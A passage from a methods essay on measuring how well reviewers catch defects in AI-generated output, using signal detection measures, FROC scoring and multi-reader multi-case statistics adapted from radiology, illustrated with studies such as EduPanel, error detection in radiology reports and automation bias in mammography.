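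AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a generally suspicious reviewer and a trusting one can have the same score. For the same reason, a good AUC doesn't guarantee sensible decisions. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026) asked eight radiologists to rate their suspicion of prostate cancer from 0 to 100. On standard scans, the average AUC was a respectable 0.86, but when reporting lesions, the radiologists had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of only 49%.

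If the two bell curves have equal width, AUC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. AUC is the chance that a random defective output raises more suspicion than a random clean one, and the difference in suspicion between them has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2.

But the widths may well be unequal, because some defects are obvious and others almost invisible, which spreads out the curve for defective outputs. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found unequal widths among airport security officers. When they instructed 31 officers to flag bags more readily, d′ fell, although the instruction should have changed only the criterion. In a second experiment, 124 officers rated their confidence, and the curve for harmless bags was about half as wide as the curve for bags with a prohibited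 item.

When the two curves have unequal widths, a change in a reviewer's criterion can look like a change in ability. Suppose a reviewer's curve for clean outputs is 0.6 times as wide as the one for defective outputs, and the reviewer flags 70% of defective outputs and 5% of clean ones. The formula gives a d′ of 2.2. After a warning about AI mistakes, the reviewer flags 84% and 20%, and d′ drops to 1.8. The curves are the same and only the criterion has moved, but a researcher relying on d′ would report that the warning made the reviewer worse at spotting defects.

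Ratings allow researchers to check for this. If they apply z to both rates at every cut-off and plot the results, curves of equal width produce a straight line with a slope of 1. Otherwise the slope s estimates the width of the clean curve divided by the width of the defective one, and a modified measure takes it into account:

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

When s is 1, dₐ equals d′. Researchers can also compute AUC directly from the pairs without assuming anything about the curves. For studies without ratings, Sterchi and colleagues advise reporting dₐ with a slope of 0.5 alongside d′. That value comes from suitcase screening, and the right one for AI outputs is unknown. Using ratings also requires assuming that reviewers draw on the same sense of suspicion when they rate an output as when they decide whether to reject it.

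### EduPanel: experts checking an AI judge

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had people check AI output with planted errors, which produced the kind of data these measures need. EduPanel is an AI system that watches a teaching video and scores it from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, with a particular learner in mind. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on the same aspects without seeing the AI's scores. In a second round they saw the AI's score and reasons for each aspect, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score.

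The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong and asked them to verify its scores rather than copy them, but didn't say that any errors had been planted. They discarded 8 of the 34 altered scores because the experts had no clear consensus on them or spotting the error took outside knowledge. They compared the remaining 26 with 80 unaltered scores that were within a point of the reference standard.

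The experts' average agreement was 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct scores. Dong and colleagues treated low agreement as suspicion and calculated an AUC of 0.77. If an agreement of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. They caught bigger errors more often, detecting 29% of scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They also caught undeserved praise (51%) more often than undeserved criticism (40%).

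With z(0.44) = −0.15 and z(0.10) = −1.28, d′ is 1.13 and c is 0.72. If the curves had equal widths, the AUC would be Φ(1.13/√2), or 0.79, close to the 0.77 that Dong and colleagues measured. A slope of 0.6, as in some baggage studies, would give about 0.70. Equal widths therefore seem a fair approximation here, although these figures pool twelve people who may have used the agreement scale differently.

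The positive c means the experts leaned toward not flagging scores. With the same d′ and a criterion of zero, they would have caught 71% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 29% of the correct scores.

The reference standard is a weak point. One researcher decided the right scores after seeing the experts' first ratings and the AI's comments, and the experts agreed with each other only moderately. Still, the AUC stayed at 0.77 or 0.78 when Dong and colleagues replaced this standard with four different averages of the experts' unaided scores. The bigger difference from ordinary review is that the experts had already scored every aspect themselves, so they could compare the AI's score with their own. A programmer who checks an agent's code has rarely written the same function first, and would probably find errors of this kind harder to notice. (The published confidence interval, 0.74 to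 0.80, covers the choice of videos but not the choice of experts.)

The experts' revisions suggest much weaker error detection than their agreement ratings do. They changed their own score 21% of the time when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of the time when it was correct. So they kept their own score in at least half of the cases where they disagreed with a planted error. The two revision rates give a d′ of 0.15, as if the same experts could hardly tell planted errors from correct scores.

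Reviewers were often right to leave their score alone, since they had given it before seeing the planted error. In code review, however, a programmer who has doubts about a defective function but merges it anyway has let the defect through. A study should therefore measure detection by asking reviewers how suspicious they are, and separately record whether they approve, repair or return the output, since that determines whether the defect escapes.

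### How suspicious should a reviewer be?

Whether a c of 0.72 is too trusting depends on how common defects are and what each mistake costs. At a suspicion level x, the defective curve is e^(d′x) times as high as the clean one. This ratio is the strength of the evidence that the output is defective. Flagging is worthwhile when the ratio exceeds a threshold β. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a general formula for β that also includes the benefits of correct decisions. If we count only the costs of mistakes, it becomes

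β = (share clean / share defective) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The best criterion is the point where the two are equal, so c = ln(β)/d′.

EduPanel's analysis included 80 correct scores and 26 planted errors, a ratio of about three to one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best c is about 1.0. The experts were a little too suspicious by this standard. A reviewer with the same d′ and this c would catch only 33% of the errors and wrongly flag 6% of the correct scores. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best c is about −1.0, which means catching 95% of the errors but sending 68% of the correct scores back for another look. Only a higher d′ would let reviewers catch as many errors with fewer false alarms.

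Chen and colleagues make a similar calculation for their AI reviewers. Per 1,000 recommendations, half of them defective, the step-by-step account prevented 7 misses and added 105 false alarms compared with no account. It would pay for itself only if a miss cost 15 times as much as a false alarm. The miss rate behind this figure comes from about four missed errors, so the 15 is very rough. It also depends on the mix. If 5% of the recommendations were defective and the models behaved in the same way, the break-even cost would be 285 times that of a false alarm. (People tend to change their criterion when defects are rare, so for them the calculation would need fresh rates.)

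### Right verdict, wrong reason

All the scores so far give full credit to the programmer who rejects the billing function only for its confusing variable names. Such lucky hits add noise to the measurement, so a study needs more cases to detect a real difference, as Chakraborty points out in *The FROC paradigm*, a chapter of an online book on imaging studies. In AI review, a lucky hit can also leave the defect in place, because the reviewer may approve the program once the agent renames the variables and resubmits it.

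Radiologists have developed several ways to record location, and each has a natural equivalent for AI outputs:

| Method | What a radiologist does | What a reviewer of an AI-written report could do |
|---|---|---|
| ROC | Rates the whole image | Rate the whole report |
| Localisation ROC (LROC) | Rates the image and marks the most suspicious place | Rate the report and select the most doubtful sentence |
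| Free-response ROC (FROC) | Marks any number of places and rates each mark | Leave any number of comments and rate each one |
| Region of interest | Rates each region that the researchers have outlined | Rate every sentence or section |

In LROC, the reviewer has to mark one place in every output, even one that looks fine. A defective output counts as a hit only if the mark is in the right place. This works well for short answers with at most one defect, but it is awkward for long reports because the reviewer cannot mark a second defect.

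FROC suits code review better, since reviewers leave comments anyway. The researchers decide whether each comment names a real defect, then compute the share of all defects that the reviewer found and the number of false comments per output. Suppose 20 programs contain 12 defects, and a reviewer leaves 15 comments, of which nine name different defects and six are false. The reviewer found 75% of the defects and made 0.3 false comments per program. Two comments about the same defect should count once. The researchers can produce a curve as before by counting only the comments above a given rating, then lowering that rating step by step.

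A reviewer can make any number of false comments on an output, however, so the area under a FROC curve is not comparable to an ordinary AUC. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of CT scans, used a common alternative called AFROC, which counts only the highest-rated false mark on each case. Applied to code, the area under this curve is roughly the chance that a reviewer rates a real defect as more suspicious than the highest-rated false comment on another program. In *FROC vs. wAFROC*, another chapter of the book, Chakraborty recommends a weighted version, which stops a few cases with many lesions from dominating the score. Nothing in the statistics restricts these methods to images, and *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* (2025) says the same of its own method.

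The harder part is deciding whether a comment identifies the defect. In imaging, scorers can usually decide by distance. Van Lohuizen and colleagues, for example, allowed a margin of 5 mm around the tumour. Distance in lines of code is a poor guide, because a reviewer can comment on the exact line that skips refunds but complain only about its formatting, while another can describe the refund problem accurately in a comment at the top of the file.

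For code, a better rule is that a comment passes if acting on it, and doing nothing else, would remove the defect. "Refunds should reduce the total" passes, and "this function is hard to follow" fails. To score a borderline comment such as "Check how the statuses are handled", the researchers could give it to a programmer who doesn't know about the defect, then test the revised program on a charge and an equal refund. Most prose can't be tested this way, so a judge has to compare the comment with the recorded description of the defect.

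Omissions need different treatment because they have no location. The region-of-interest method can handle them if the regions are requirements instead of passages. For each instruction in the original request, the reviewer would rate how likely the program is to violate it. This makes scoring simple, but it gives the reviewer a checklist, which could raise the detection rate. The results would then apply only to reviewers who have such a list.

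Some comments will remain doubtful under any rule. For ambiguous marks in imaging, Chakraborty advises asking a radiologist who is not one of the study's readers, and warns against defining "close enough" too rigidly. Judging case by case risks inconsistency. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* addresses this by having the owner of the test rule on any doubtful mark that no written principle covers, and having later markers apply that ruling to similar cases.

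Researchers can also measure how well the judges agree. Chen and colleagues sorted the AI models' 934 reasons for rejecting correct recommendations into four categories. Two people independently classified a sample of 103 without knowing which model or condition each came from. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.87, and their agreement with two AI judges ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. Judges are likely to disagree more when matching free comments to particular defects in a long program, because these explanations were short and the categories were broad. In *FindTheFlaws*, even experts often described different problems in the same flawed answer. Researchers can show how much such disagreement affects the detection rate by reporting it twice, once with the doubtful comments counted as hits and once with them counted as misses.

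## Separating differences between reviewers from differences between outputs

Suppose six programmers check the same 20 defective billing programs and find half of the defects on average. Their 120 judgements are not independent, so treating them like 120 coin tosses would give the wrong uncertainty. If the defect in one program is unusually hard to spot, most of the six programmers will miss it, and a programmer who skims will miss defects in many programs.

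To see how much this matters, we can split the variation into parts. A yes-or-no judgement that is right half the time has a variance of 0.25. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 0.02 of this comes from differences between reviewers and 0.08 from differences between outputs. The remaining 0.15 comes from everything else, such as lapses of attention or a defect that one reviewer happens to have met before. The first part averages out over only six reviewers and the second over only 20 outputs, so the standard error of the detection rate is

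√(0.02/6 + 0.08/20 + 0.15/120) = 0.093

If the 120 judgements were independent, the standard error would be √(0.25/120), or 0.046, and the 95% interval around the detection rate of 50% would run from 41% to 59%. Because they are not independent, the interval runs from about 32% to 68%, and the judgements give about as much information as 29 independent ones.

The same formula shows what a larger study would gain:

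| Reviewers | Outputs | Judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 120 | 0.093 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 0.067 |
| 6 | 200 | 1,200 | 0.062 |
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 0.063 |

A test with 12 reviewers and 40 outputs is about as precise as one with an unlimited number of reviewers and 20 outputs, because adding reviewers doesn't reduce the chance variation from which 20 outputs were chosen.

### Results that disappeared

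An early draft of *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) contained this mistake. Kwon compared several versions of an AI code-review system, so the reviewers were AI models rather than people. Each version reviewed eight source files three times, and each file had a planted defect. One version found the defect in 22 of its 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. A standard test that treats each version's 24 runs as independent gives a p-value of 0.017, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

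However, repeated runs on the same file mostly agreed. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and version, the three runs either all found the defect or all missed it. Kwon therefore redid the analysis with the file as the unit. The two versions tied on three files, and the better one won on the other five. If neither version were really better, each of those five files would be like a coin toss, and five tosses all land the same way 2 times in 32. The p-value is then 0.0625. Another apparently significant result, against an outside tool, went from 0.019 to 0.109. (Correcting only for the fact that there were four comparisons would also have removed both results.)

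Kwon rightly concludes that the study could not have detected a moderate effect, not that there was none. Kwon calculates that detecting one would take 12 to 25 files, and that running the same eight files more often would not help.

A study can also have too few reviewers. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own benchmark, in which eight language models summarised sentences as emojis. Three Bangla speakers each rated how well every model's emojis captured the emotion of 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings. Under the usual analysis, which averages the three people's ratings and treats only the sentences as a sample, 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models were significant. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three people as a sample too, none were.

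The raters' disagreements about which models were better were larger than the average differences between the models. Leaving out one rater moved Claude 3 Haiku from third place to first, and leaving out a different one moved it to last. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would need 27 raters, and that with three raters even 500,000 sentences would not be enough. No research on language-model output has come much closer to the imaging analysis. But the raters gave preferences, and there was no reference standard to score them against, so the study has no detection rate.

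*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such errors can matter in larger datasets. The paper used real ratings to simulate comparisons between a model that matched human ratings and a copy with some of its responses altered at random. In one dataset, 123 people had each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 if the simulation drew new raters for every conversation, and 0.045 if it kept the same raters throughout. In another dataset, the same people had rated each batch of 20 social media comments, and allowing for the batches raised the number of ratings needed to detect the difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

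### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

Most studies compare two review conditions, such as checking code with and without an AI assistant. Some of the variation then cancels out, because a strong reviewer is usually strong in both conditions and a hard output is usually hard in both. The model that Obuchowski and Rockette published in 1995 keeps track of how much cancels. It starts with one score for each reviewer in each condition, such as an AUC, and describes the score of reviewer j in condition i as a sum:

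score_ij = μ + τ_i + R_j + (τR)_ij + ε_ij

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The overall average score |
| τ_i | How much condition i raises or lowers scores on average |
| R_j | How much better or worse reviewer j is than average |
| (τR)_ij | How much more or less than average condition i helps reviewer j in particular |
| ε_ij | Error from the choice of outputs and from the reviewer's own inconsistency |

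*Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* (Hillis, Smith and Chen, 2022) explains that the same reader can interpret the same image differently on another day. This is why the last row has a second source of error.

An ordinary analysis of variance assumes that the errors are independent. Here they can't be, since everyone judged the same outputs. If the test set happens to contain easy defects, every reviewer's score will be too high. The model describes these links with three covariances:

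- Cov1 is between one reviewer's errors in the two conditions.
- Cov2 is between two reviewers' errors in the same condition.
- Cov3 is between two reviewers' errors in different conditions.

Cov2 is larger than Cov3 when the difficulty of an output depends on the condition. Suppose an AI assistant helps reviewers find wrong dates but not skipped refunds. A test set with many wrong dates will then raise every reviewer's score with the assistant, but not without it.

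With J reviewers who all work in both conditions, the variance of the difference between the two average scores is

(2/J) × [σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov1 + (J − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

where σ²_TR is the variance of (τR)_ij and σ²_ε is the variance of ε_ij. R_j has dropped out because each reviewer serves as their own comparison. As J grows, the first three terms shrink towards zero, but the last one doesn't, because (J − 1)/J approaches 1. The variance therefore approaches 2(Cov2 − Cov3), and only a larger set of outputs can reduce it further.

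*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) gives real values for these terms, taken from a study by Van Dyke in which five radiologists used two kinds of MRI scan to look for a tear in the aorta. Of the 114 patients, 45 had one. The values were 0.00020 for σ²_TR, 0.00080 for σ²_ε, 0.00035 for Cov1, 0.00034 for Cov2 and 0.00024 for Cov3. With these values, the formula gives a standard error of 0.021 for the difference in AUC. Using ten radiologists would have reduced it to 0.018 and using a hundred to 0.015, but no number of radiologists could have brought it below 0.014. Keeping five radiologists and doubling the number of patients would have reduced it to 0.016.

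The floor is not always this high. Hillis and Schartz express it as a difference between two correlations, which was 0.13 in Van Dyke's study but between −0.02 and 0.01 in 20 other imaging comparisons. All 20 used data from only two original studies, so they are weaker evidence than 20 independent comparisons would be. When two conditions are similar, the floor is close to zero and adding reviewers helps more. Nobody appears to have estimated the floor for AI review. I expect it to be high when comparing unaided review with review using an assistant that finds only some kinds of defect.

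### Other ways to analyse the same data

Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz had published a different method in 1992. It measures how much each output contributes to a reviewer's score by recalculating the score without it. Take the reviewer from the AUC example, who rated three defective programs 5, 4 and 2 and three clean ones 3, 2 and 1, for an AUC of 0.83. Without the defective program rated 2, the AUC would rise to 1, so that program's "pseudovalue" is 6 × 0.83 − 5 × 1 = 0. Without the defective program rated 5, the AUC would fall to 0.75, so that program's pseudovalue is 1.25. Programs that the reviewer judged poorly get low pseudovalues. An analysis of variance on the pseudovalues then treats both reviewers and outputs as random samples.

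The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method gives the same answer as the Obuchowski-Rockette method when its covariances are estimated by leaving out one case at a time. Hillis and Schartz regard the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method as a special case, because the Obuchowski-Rockette method also works with other ways of estimating the covariances and with more study designs. Researchers planning a new study of AI review have little reason to use the older Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method, but they will often see it in the imaging literature.

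Gallas's method treats AUC as an average over pairs of one defective and one clean output. Statisticians call such an average a U-statistic, and its variance has an exact formula. This makes it easy to plan a study whose mix of defective and clean outputs differs from the pilot study's. The method works only for U-statistics, so it cannot analyse d′.

Gallas's test also has a weakness when two conditions are nearly the same. Hillis showed that its statistic for two conditions equals Obuchowski and Rockette's without the rule that Cov2 must be at least as large as Cov3. Without that rule, the estimated variance can be negative, in which case the test can't be done. This happened in about 10% of Hillis's simulations of two identical conditions with three readers and 50 cases, and in 0.3% with ten readers and 100 cases. A company comparing two slightly different layouts of its review screen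 should therefore keep the rule.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the main alternative is mixed-effects logistic regression. It models the probability p that a reviewer judges an output correctly:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·x + u_j + v_k

Here x is 1 in the new condition and 0 in the old one, u_j is the skill of reviewer j, and v_k is the easiness of output k. Researchers fit the model to the defective outputs to study the detection rate, and separately to the clean ones to study false alarms. *Explainable transfer learning ensemble AI model for lung ultrasound pneumothorax detection* analyses clinicians' readings in this way and notes that the model's main advantage is that it can include other influences. In AI review, these could be years of experience, time spent or type of defect. The method also handles missing data, so it suits studies in which each reviewer sees only some of the outputs.

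Including u_j and v_k is not enough, because the formula above still assumes that the new condition helps every reviewer and every output equally, on the scale of the formula. The secondary analysis in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* adjusts for readers and cases the same way, although its primary analysis uses the Obuchowski-Rockette method. In Sadab and Sakhawat's data, the raters preferred different models, and adjusting for generous and strict raters would have missed this. A study of AI review should also let the effect of the condition vary between reviewers and between outputs. This requires a reasonable number of both, and with only eight outputs a simple test like Kwon's is safer.

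Ratings and verdicts can also lead to different conclusions, so it makes sense to collect both. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* collected both for every case, and analyzed the ratings with the Obuchowski-Rockette method and the verdicts with mixed-effects models. AI assistance slightly improved the AUC but did not significantly change accuracy.

When there are very few reviewers, a Bayesian analysis can add information from earlier research. *Interpretable Bayesian Modeling for Multireader Multicase Studies* (Jacobs, Steffen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two models for yes-or-no verdicts. The simpler one uses only each reader's total of correct answers. In simulations it had lower error than a basic linear model, especially when readers were few and differed a lot. But it treats readers' totals as independent, even though readers who share a set of hard cases will all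 do badly. The second model uses the individual verdicts and includes the difficulty of each case, so it is better for AI review. Jacobs and colleagues could base their starting assumptions on many earlier imaging studies. AI review has much less earlier research, so with four reviewers the conclusions could depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions.

### Which reviewers and outputs the result covers

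Researchers have to decide whether their result should hold for new reviewers, new outputs or both, because the analysis differs. Hillis and Schartz describe three possibilities and give the number of cases that five readers would need to detect an AUC difference of 0.05 with a probability (power) of 80%, using Van Dyke's figures:

| The result should hold for | Cases needed | Example in AI review |
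|---|---|---|
| New reviewers and new outputs | 213 | A claim about how well programmers check AI-written code |
| The same reviewers, new outputs | 126 | A firm whose five auditors will do all its checking |
| New reviewers, the same outputs | 166 | A fixed certification test for future reviewers |

The narrower claims need fewer cases because they exclude one source of variation. For example, a paired t-test on the reviewers' scores is enough to compare two conditions if the claim covers new reviewers but only the same outputs.

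A narrow claim is fine if the researchers state that it is narrow. Hillis and Schartz complain that papers too often leave the scope of their claims unclear. They recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any claim about readers in general. With fewer, they would restrict the claim to the readers in the study. By the same logic, Dissanayake and colleagues' study can support a claim about programmers in general, but only for the six defects it used.

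### Who reviews which outputs

In the fully crossed design, every reviewer judges every output in both conditions, so reviewers may remember in the second condition what they found in the first. A programmer who found the skipped refunds on Monday will know where to look on Friday. Imaging studies usually leave time between the two readings. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues, 2014), a review of 51 studies, reports gaps from three hours to two months, with a median of four weeks. A month may be too short for a reviewer to forget a bug that took half an hour to work out.

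One solution is to use different outputs in each condition, so that nobody sees the same program twice. However, differences in difficulty between outputs then no longer cancel out. Cov1 and Cov3 become zero, and the floor on the variance rises from 2(Cov2 − Cov3) to 2 × Cov2. With Van Dyke's figures, the floor more than triples. It is better to divide the outputs in half. Half of the reviewers check the first half of the outputs with the assistant and the second half without it, and the other reviewers do the reverse. Nobody sees an output twice, but every output appears in both conditions, and researchers can analyse the results with mixed-effects logistic regression.

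Time is the other constraint. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* typically took 29 minutes per question. At that rate, a reviewer who checks 170 outputs in two conditions needs 164 hours, or about four working weeks. The split-plot design reduces the load by dividing reviewers and outputs into groups. Each group has its own outputs, and everyone in the group reviews all of them in both conditions.

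With the invented figures from the start of this section, suppose that 12 reviewers have time for 20 outputs each. If they all review the same 20, the standard error of their detection rate is 0.079. If the researchers form two groups of six and give each group its own 20 outputs, the standard error falls to 0.066 with no extra reviewing. But the researchers have to find and verify 40 outputs instead of 20, so the design is worthwhile when reviewing takes more effort than preparing the test set.

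Some comparisons, such as novices against experts, require separate groups of reviewers. In *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI*, the same four readers judged mammograms with and without contrast, while a different four read the MRI scans. With separate groups, differences in ability between reviewers no longer cancel out, so the study needs more people. Hillis and Schartz calculate that two groups of ten readers with 135 cases have the same power as a single group of eight who read 134 cases in both conditions.

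In a comparison of novices with experts, the number of people matters more than the number of judgements. A thousand judgements from ten novices still sample only ten people. *Who and What?* (2026) illustrates how misleading the number of judgements can be by repeating Pei and Jurgens's 2023 analysis of POPQUORN, a set of human annotations. The analysis produced significant effects when it allowed only for differences between items, but none of them stayed significant when it also allowed for differences between annotators.

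### How many reviewers and outputs

In Van Dyke's study, the average AUC was 0.941 with one kind of scan and 0.897 with the other. The difference narrowly missed significance, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.088. Hillis and Schartz use the study to plan a larger one that would have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05:

| Readers | Cases needed | Total readings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 | – |
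| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 7 | 148 | 2,072 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

The total amount of reading hardly changes from five to eight readers, so the choice depends on whether readers or verified cases are harder to find. Three readers are too few, since according to the same formulas the study's power would level off at about 60% however many cases they read. Three people provide very little information about how much readers in general differ.

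A study also needs a minimum number of outputs, however many reviewers it has. With Van Dyke's figures, even an unlimited number of readers would need about 75 cases. With six cases, they could reliably detect only differences in AUC of about 0.18 or more. The formula is unreliable for so few cases, but 0.18 is well above the average difference of 0.05 in Dendumrongsup and colleagues' review. A study of AI review with a handful of tasks could therefore recruit hundreds of people and still miss an improvement of the size that imaging studies usually find.

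Subtle defects probably require larger studies. Van Dyke's radiologists had an average AUC of 0.92, while EduPanel's experts scored 0.77 on planted errors. Hillis and Schartz's formula relating measurement error to AUC gives an error variance about 2.3 times as high at 0.77 as at 0.92. All else equal, six reviewers would need about 390 outputs rather than 170.

These numbers carry over to AI review only as a rough guide, because everything else probably won't stay the same. Researchers should estimate the variances from their own pilot study. They can then do the calculation with Hillis and Schartz's free program, and use a method from Hillis and colleagues to test a planned analysis on simulated ratings that match the pilot study. Borrowing values from published studies is risky even in imaging. Hillis and Schartz found that 14 of the 20 estimates of σ²_TR in one much-used paper were larger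 than is mathematically possible for readers who do at least as well as guessing. They suspect that the researchers forgot to divide by the number of cases.

A company that wants to know whether ten minutes of review works as well as twenty needs a different test. It must first choose the largest loss it would accept, say 0.03 in AUC. The shorter review passes only if the whole 95% interval for the loss lies below 0.03. If the two lengths are equally good, the study must be able to detect a difference of 0.03 instead of 0.05, which takes far more outputs and probably more reviewers. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that the two are equally good, because a study with three reviewers and ten outputs will nearly always fail to find one.

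### What imaging studies leave out

Radiologists have had these methods for decades and still report them badly. The 51 studies in Dendumrongsup and colleagues' review had a median of six readers. Of these studies, 21 (41%) showed no ROC curve. Thirteen (25%) gave no results for individual readers, so nobody can tell whether one unusual reader skewed the average. Only six reported training readers to use the rating scale. In 28, it was unclear whether readers knew how common disease was in the test set, and knowing this can affect how hard people look.

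The interpretation was also often flawed. Sixteen studies took the lack of a significant difference as a sign that the two methods were equivalent. Others attributed it to too few cases, or claimed the new method was better anyway.

Poor reporting also limits what later researchers can do with the results. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* pools studies in which the same radiologists read the same CT scans with and without AI. None of these studies reported the individual readings or the correlations within readers, so the meta-analysis had to treat the paired results as independent. According to the paper, this probably makes its confidence intervals too narrow.

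Studies of AI review could avoid this with little effort by publishing one row for every judgement, with an anonymous code for the reviewer, a code for the output, the condition, the rating and the verdict. Anyone could then redo the analysis for a different scope or use the variances to plan the next study. Sadab and Sakhawat could overturn their own leaderboard only because they kept all 6,960 ratings separate.

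## How detection depends on expertise

Hospitals and software companies tend to give their most important checks to senior people, on the assumption that they miss less. Testing this requires a definition of "expertise", which can mean knowledge of the subject, practice at checking, or familiarity with AI tools. Reviewers who know the subject know what the output should contain, for example that a refund lowers a member's total. Those with practice at checking have learned where errors tend to go unnoticed, and to compare one part of a document with another. Those familiar with AI tools have some idea of how these systems fail. A reviewer can have one kind of expertise without the others; a professional proofreader, for example, may have practice at checking but not know the subject.

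Most studies compare people by seniority, which mixes knowledge with practice and leaves out familiarity with AI. Benk and Miller's word-list experiment came closer to isolating knowledge, and greater knowledge was associated with a higher d′.

### Searching reports for inserted errors

*GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 2024 study by Gertz and colleagues, an early test of how well radiologists catch errors by reading colleagues' scan reports. The researchers took 200 reports from one institution and inserted 150 errors into 100 of them, including omissions and confusions of left and right. Two senior radiologists, two attending physicians (qualified specialists) and two residents (doctors training to be specialists) searched for the errors. The senior radiologists found 89.3% on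 average, and the attendings and residents averaged 80.0%.

The better of the two seniors found 94.7%, so the other must have found about 84%. The gap between the two seniors was larger than the gap between seniors and juniors, and two readers per level are too few to support a general claim about seniority. The study also used reports written by radiologists, not by AI.

A larger study of the same kind appeared in 2026. Shen, Wu and colleagues, in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, had four radiologists at each level read the same 100 emergency reports from a Chinese hospital. Half of the reports were correct, and the other half contained 64 inserted errors. Pooling the published counts for the four readers at each level gives these detection rates:

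| Type of error | Number | Seniors | Attendings | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted word or finding | 12 | 75% | 67% | 44% |
| Wrong word inserted | 8 | 88% | 59% | 41% |
| Spelling | 14 | 77% | 64% | 54% |
| Left and right confused | 18 | 88% | 75% | 57% |
| Other (dates, units, numbering) | 12 | 77% | 65% | 23% |
| All | 64 | 81% | 68% | 45% |

(One attending's counts by type add up to three fewer than that reader's total, which hardly changes the percentages.)

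The pattern also held for individuals. The 12 radiologists worked in two groups of six, with two from each level. In both groups, the two seniors ranked highest, followed by the two attendings and then the two residents. If seniority made no difference, this order would occur by chance once in 90 times in one group and once in 8,100 in both. Seniors and residents alike raised between two and five false alarms per 100 reports, so the seniors did better by distinguishing defective reports from sound ones more accurately (a higher d′) rather than by objecting more readily (a lower criterion).

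The gap between residents and seniors was widest for "other" errors, which seem to require the least medical knowledge. In one example, a liver lesion measures 1.2 cm in one section of the report and 1.2 mm in the next. Anyone could spot this by comparing the two sections, but residents found only 23% of "other" errors, while seniors found 77%. This suggests to me that much of the seniors' advantage came from practice at checking. The evidence is thin, since there were only 12 errors of this type, and Shen and colleagues call their results by error type exploratory.

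One group of six worked under conditions meant to match those of an AI model that had first been given sample reports with their errors explained, including a confusion of left and right. The two residents in that group found 81% of the left-right errors, while the two in the other group found 33%. If the samples caused this difference, a short lesson can replace some of what seniority provides. But with only two residents in each group, the difference may just be between the people.

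### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

In other studies, radiologists first see a suggestion from an AI system, and researchers look at what happens when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) measured automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system, in 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging, and a supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

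| Experience (number of radiologists) | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestions were correct. A study that used only correct suggestions would have concluded that novices are as good as experts. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group, five radiologists with more than 15 years of experience on average, did more than twice as well as the least experienced group but still got over half of the ratings wrong.

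All of the readings were assisted, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have rated those 12 mammograms alone. The most experienced may have resisted the AI's suggestions, or they may have been better at judging difficult mammograms. Resistance seems to explain some of the gap, because when the AI suggested too high a category, Dratsch and colleagues scored the radiologists' bias towards the suggestion at 4.0 for the least experienced and 1.2 for the most experienced. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, uses a stricter rule, counting an answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This excludes unrelated mistakes but still counts residents who would have reached the same wrong answer unaided.

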